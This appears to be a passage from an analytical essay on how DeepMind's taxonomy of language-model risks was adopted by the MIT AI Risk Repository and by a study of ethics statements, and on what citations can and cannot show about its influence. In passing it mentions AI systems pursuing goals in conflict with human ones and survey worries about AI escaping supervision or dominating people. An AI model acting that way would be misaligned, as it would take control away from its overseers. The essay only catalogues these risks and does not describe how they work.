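The team sorted the risks using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. Researchers choose an existing framework and try to place every item in it. When some items don't fit, they change the headings and try again. This is faster than starting with no headings, but the first framework can influence how they see everything that follows.

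For the types of harm, they started from the 2022 version of the taxonomy. They gave three reasons:

- It and its related papers were among the most cited in their review.
- Its set of categories was one of the most comprehensive.
- Its authors had updated it over several publications.

The first reason is the most likely to depend on DeepMind's name, since readers may have noticed and cited the taxonomy partly because of where it came from. The second is about the taxonomy's content, which did not require a frontier lab. The third depends partly on DeepMind, which employed a team that could keep returning to the subject, although a university group could have done the same.

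The Repository also needed a framework for the causes of risks, and the team chose a 2016 paper by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. They again mentioned citations, noting that his paper had 116, the fifth most among those they had identified. They also found it simple, comprehensive and clear in its definitions. So an academic without a frontier lab could meet much the same criteria.

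### What the Repository had to add

Slattery and colleagues found that many risks did not fit DeepMind's headings. The most common of these were failures of AI systems themselves, attacks on those systems, and competition between developers or weak regulation. Their final version has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The seventh domain includes systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, have dangerous capabilities, or are unreliable or hard to understand.

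This is partly because the Repository covers AI in general and includes more distant risks. But attacks on language models were already a problem in 2021, and the Stanford report had a chapter on them. If the Repository's creators had started from that report, they would have had less to add about security and accidents, but they would first have had to extract a list from its chapters.

More than three quarters of the documents in the Repository cover the safety and failures of AI systems. DeepMind's taxonomy does not, even though the Repository's creators considered it one of the most comprehensive. On average, the documents cover eight of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20.

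DeepMind's decision to leave out harms from building a model was in line with the field's emphasis. Only 13% of the risks classified in the Repository arise before a system is deployed, while 62% arise afterwards. This weakens the suspicion that the company's interests explain the exclusion, but only slightly, because some of the later lists may have followed DeepMind's example.

Slattery and colleagues recommend the Repository to companies, regulators and auditors as a checklist. Anyone who uses it that way is also using an adapted form of DeepMind's headings, perhaps without having heard of the taxonomy. But usually only one person classified each risk, and nobody has formally tested whether independent users would put new risks under the same headings.

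### Why a study of ethics statements chose it

Karamolegkou and colleagues also had to choose among existing lists for their 2024 study of ethics statements. They wanted to sort the concerns from the statements and their survey, and to find out which ones earlier researchers had overlooked.

The researchers searched about 8,000 papers for statements. Two of them marked the concerns in each one, and a third settled their disagreements. After removing duplicates, they had 166 concerns from the papers and 189 from the survey. They assigned these by hand to the taxonomy's six areas and put anything that didn't fit under "Miscellaneous".

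An appendix gives the reasons for the choice, none of which mentions DeepMind. The work was designed as a taxonomy, whereas most of the others considered discussed problems without trying to classify them. It also covered a broad range of risks, and its area on human-computer interaction fit many of the survey answers. The appendix compares this area with the "trust and relationships" category of Dinan and colleagues.

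Their comparison also included the Stanford report and the paper by Dinan and colleagues, but not the Parrots paper or the one by Kenton and colleagues. Those two each make an argument rather than dividing the whole subject into categories, so they would have been little use for sorting concerns. The taxonomy's form mattered more to these researchers than any new risk it contained.

They used the headings more loosely than DeepMind had. For example, they put surveillance and censorship under information hazards, and disinformation under misinformation. The taxonomy puts all three under malicious uses, because someone has to do them on purpose. The headings were useful to these researchers even where they didn't follow DeepMind's reasoning.

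About four fifths of the 55 concerns in the "Miscellaneous" group came only from the survey. Some respondents worried that AI might become conscious, dominate people or escape supervision. The group also included accountability and transparency. Several of these concerns would fit the domain that the Repository added, so two independent projects found similar gaps in the taxonomy.

### What the press led with in 2021

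Most reporters were more interested in DeepMind's models than in its list of risks. *Fortune* and *The Verge* both led with Gopher, and *The Verge*'s headline was about the model's 280 billion parameters. *MIT Technology Review* led with RETRO, which DeepMind said could match much larger models. Tech Brew's article on all three papers gave the taxonomy more attention.

DeepMind had encouraged this emphasis on Gopher by putting it first in the announcement. The model gave reporters a reason to cover the release, so some readers probably learned of the taxonomy from an article about Gopher. But the early coverage is poor evidence that the press treated the risks as important news because a lab had announced them.

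### Why citations can't show what caused the taxonomy's reach

The Parrots paper and the Stanford report have both received more citations than the taxonomy. A document could therefore reach many researchers in 2021 without a frontier lab's endorsement. It is harder to say how much DeepMind's name helped the taxonomy, because the main documents of that year differ in so many ways:

| Document | Lab involved | Access to models | Form |
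|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind taxonomy | DeepMind | Gopher, with little visible use | List of 21 risks |
| Parrots paper | Google staff, against the company's wishes | None needed | Argument about model size |
| Stanford report | None as publisher | Some researchers could query GPT-3 | 200-page survey |
| Tamkin and colleagues | OpenAI, with Stanford | OpenAI's staff had GPT-3 | Summary of a workshop |
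| Dinan and colleagues | Facebook, with universities | Included a chatbot anyone could download | Guide to chatbot safety |
| Kenton and colleagues | DeepMind | None needed | Definitions and argument |

Of these papers, only the taxonomy is a full list of risks in a standard format, and only the taxonomy was released by a company together with its own new model. If it had more readers than the paper by Kenton and colleagues, the format could explain the difference, but so could the launch of Gopher or the broader subject. The company's name alone couldn't, because both papers came from DeepMind. Separating the other causes would require a comparison such as a plain list of risks from a university, or a second DeepMind list published without a model.

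Researchers also cite papers for reasons other than an interest in risks. Many cite the Stanford report because it introduced the term "foundation model", and many cite the Parrots paper for the phrase "stochastic parrot", but the taxonomy did not give the field a popular phrase.

The taxonomy's users are hard to count because it has two versions. Karamolegkou and colleagues cite the 2021 paper but use some headings from the 2022 version, while Slattery and colleagues chose the 2022 version and also consulted the related papers. A count for either version alone would miss some users, and adding the two counts would include some papers twice, such as the American guide, whose bibliography lists both versions.

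A small early advantage can also grow. Suppose two equally good lists appear at the same time, one from a famous lab and one from a university. In the first year, the lab's list gets 20 citations and the university's gets 10, only because more people have heard of the lab. Later researchers choose between them in proportion to the citations each already has. After another 300 citations, the lab's list has 220 and the university's has 110, so the lead has grown from 10 to 110 even though nobody after the first year considered the lab's name.

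The Repository lists citations as a reason for choosing the taxonomy, so DeepMind's name may have helped indirectly by attracting those citations, even if it did not impress the Repository's creators. But the taxonomy also had to suit their purpose, and a company's name could not have made its categories fit so many of the risks they had collected.
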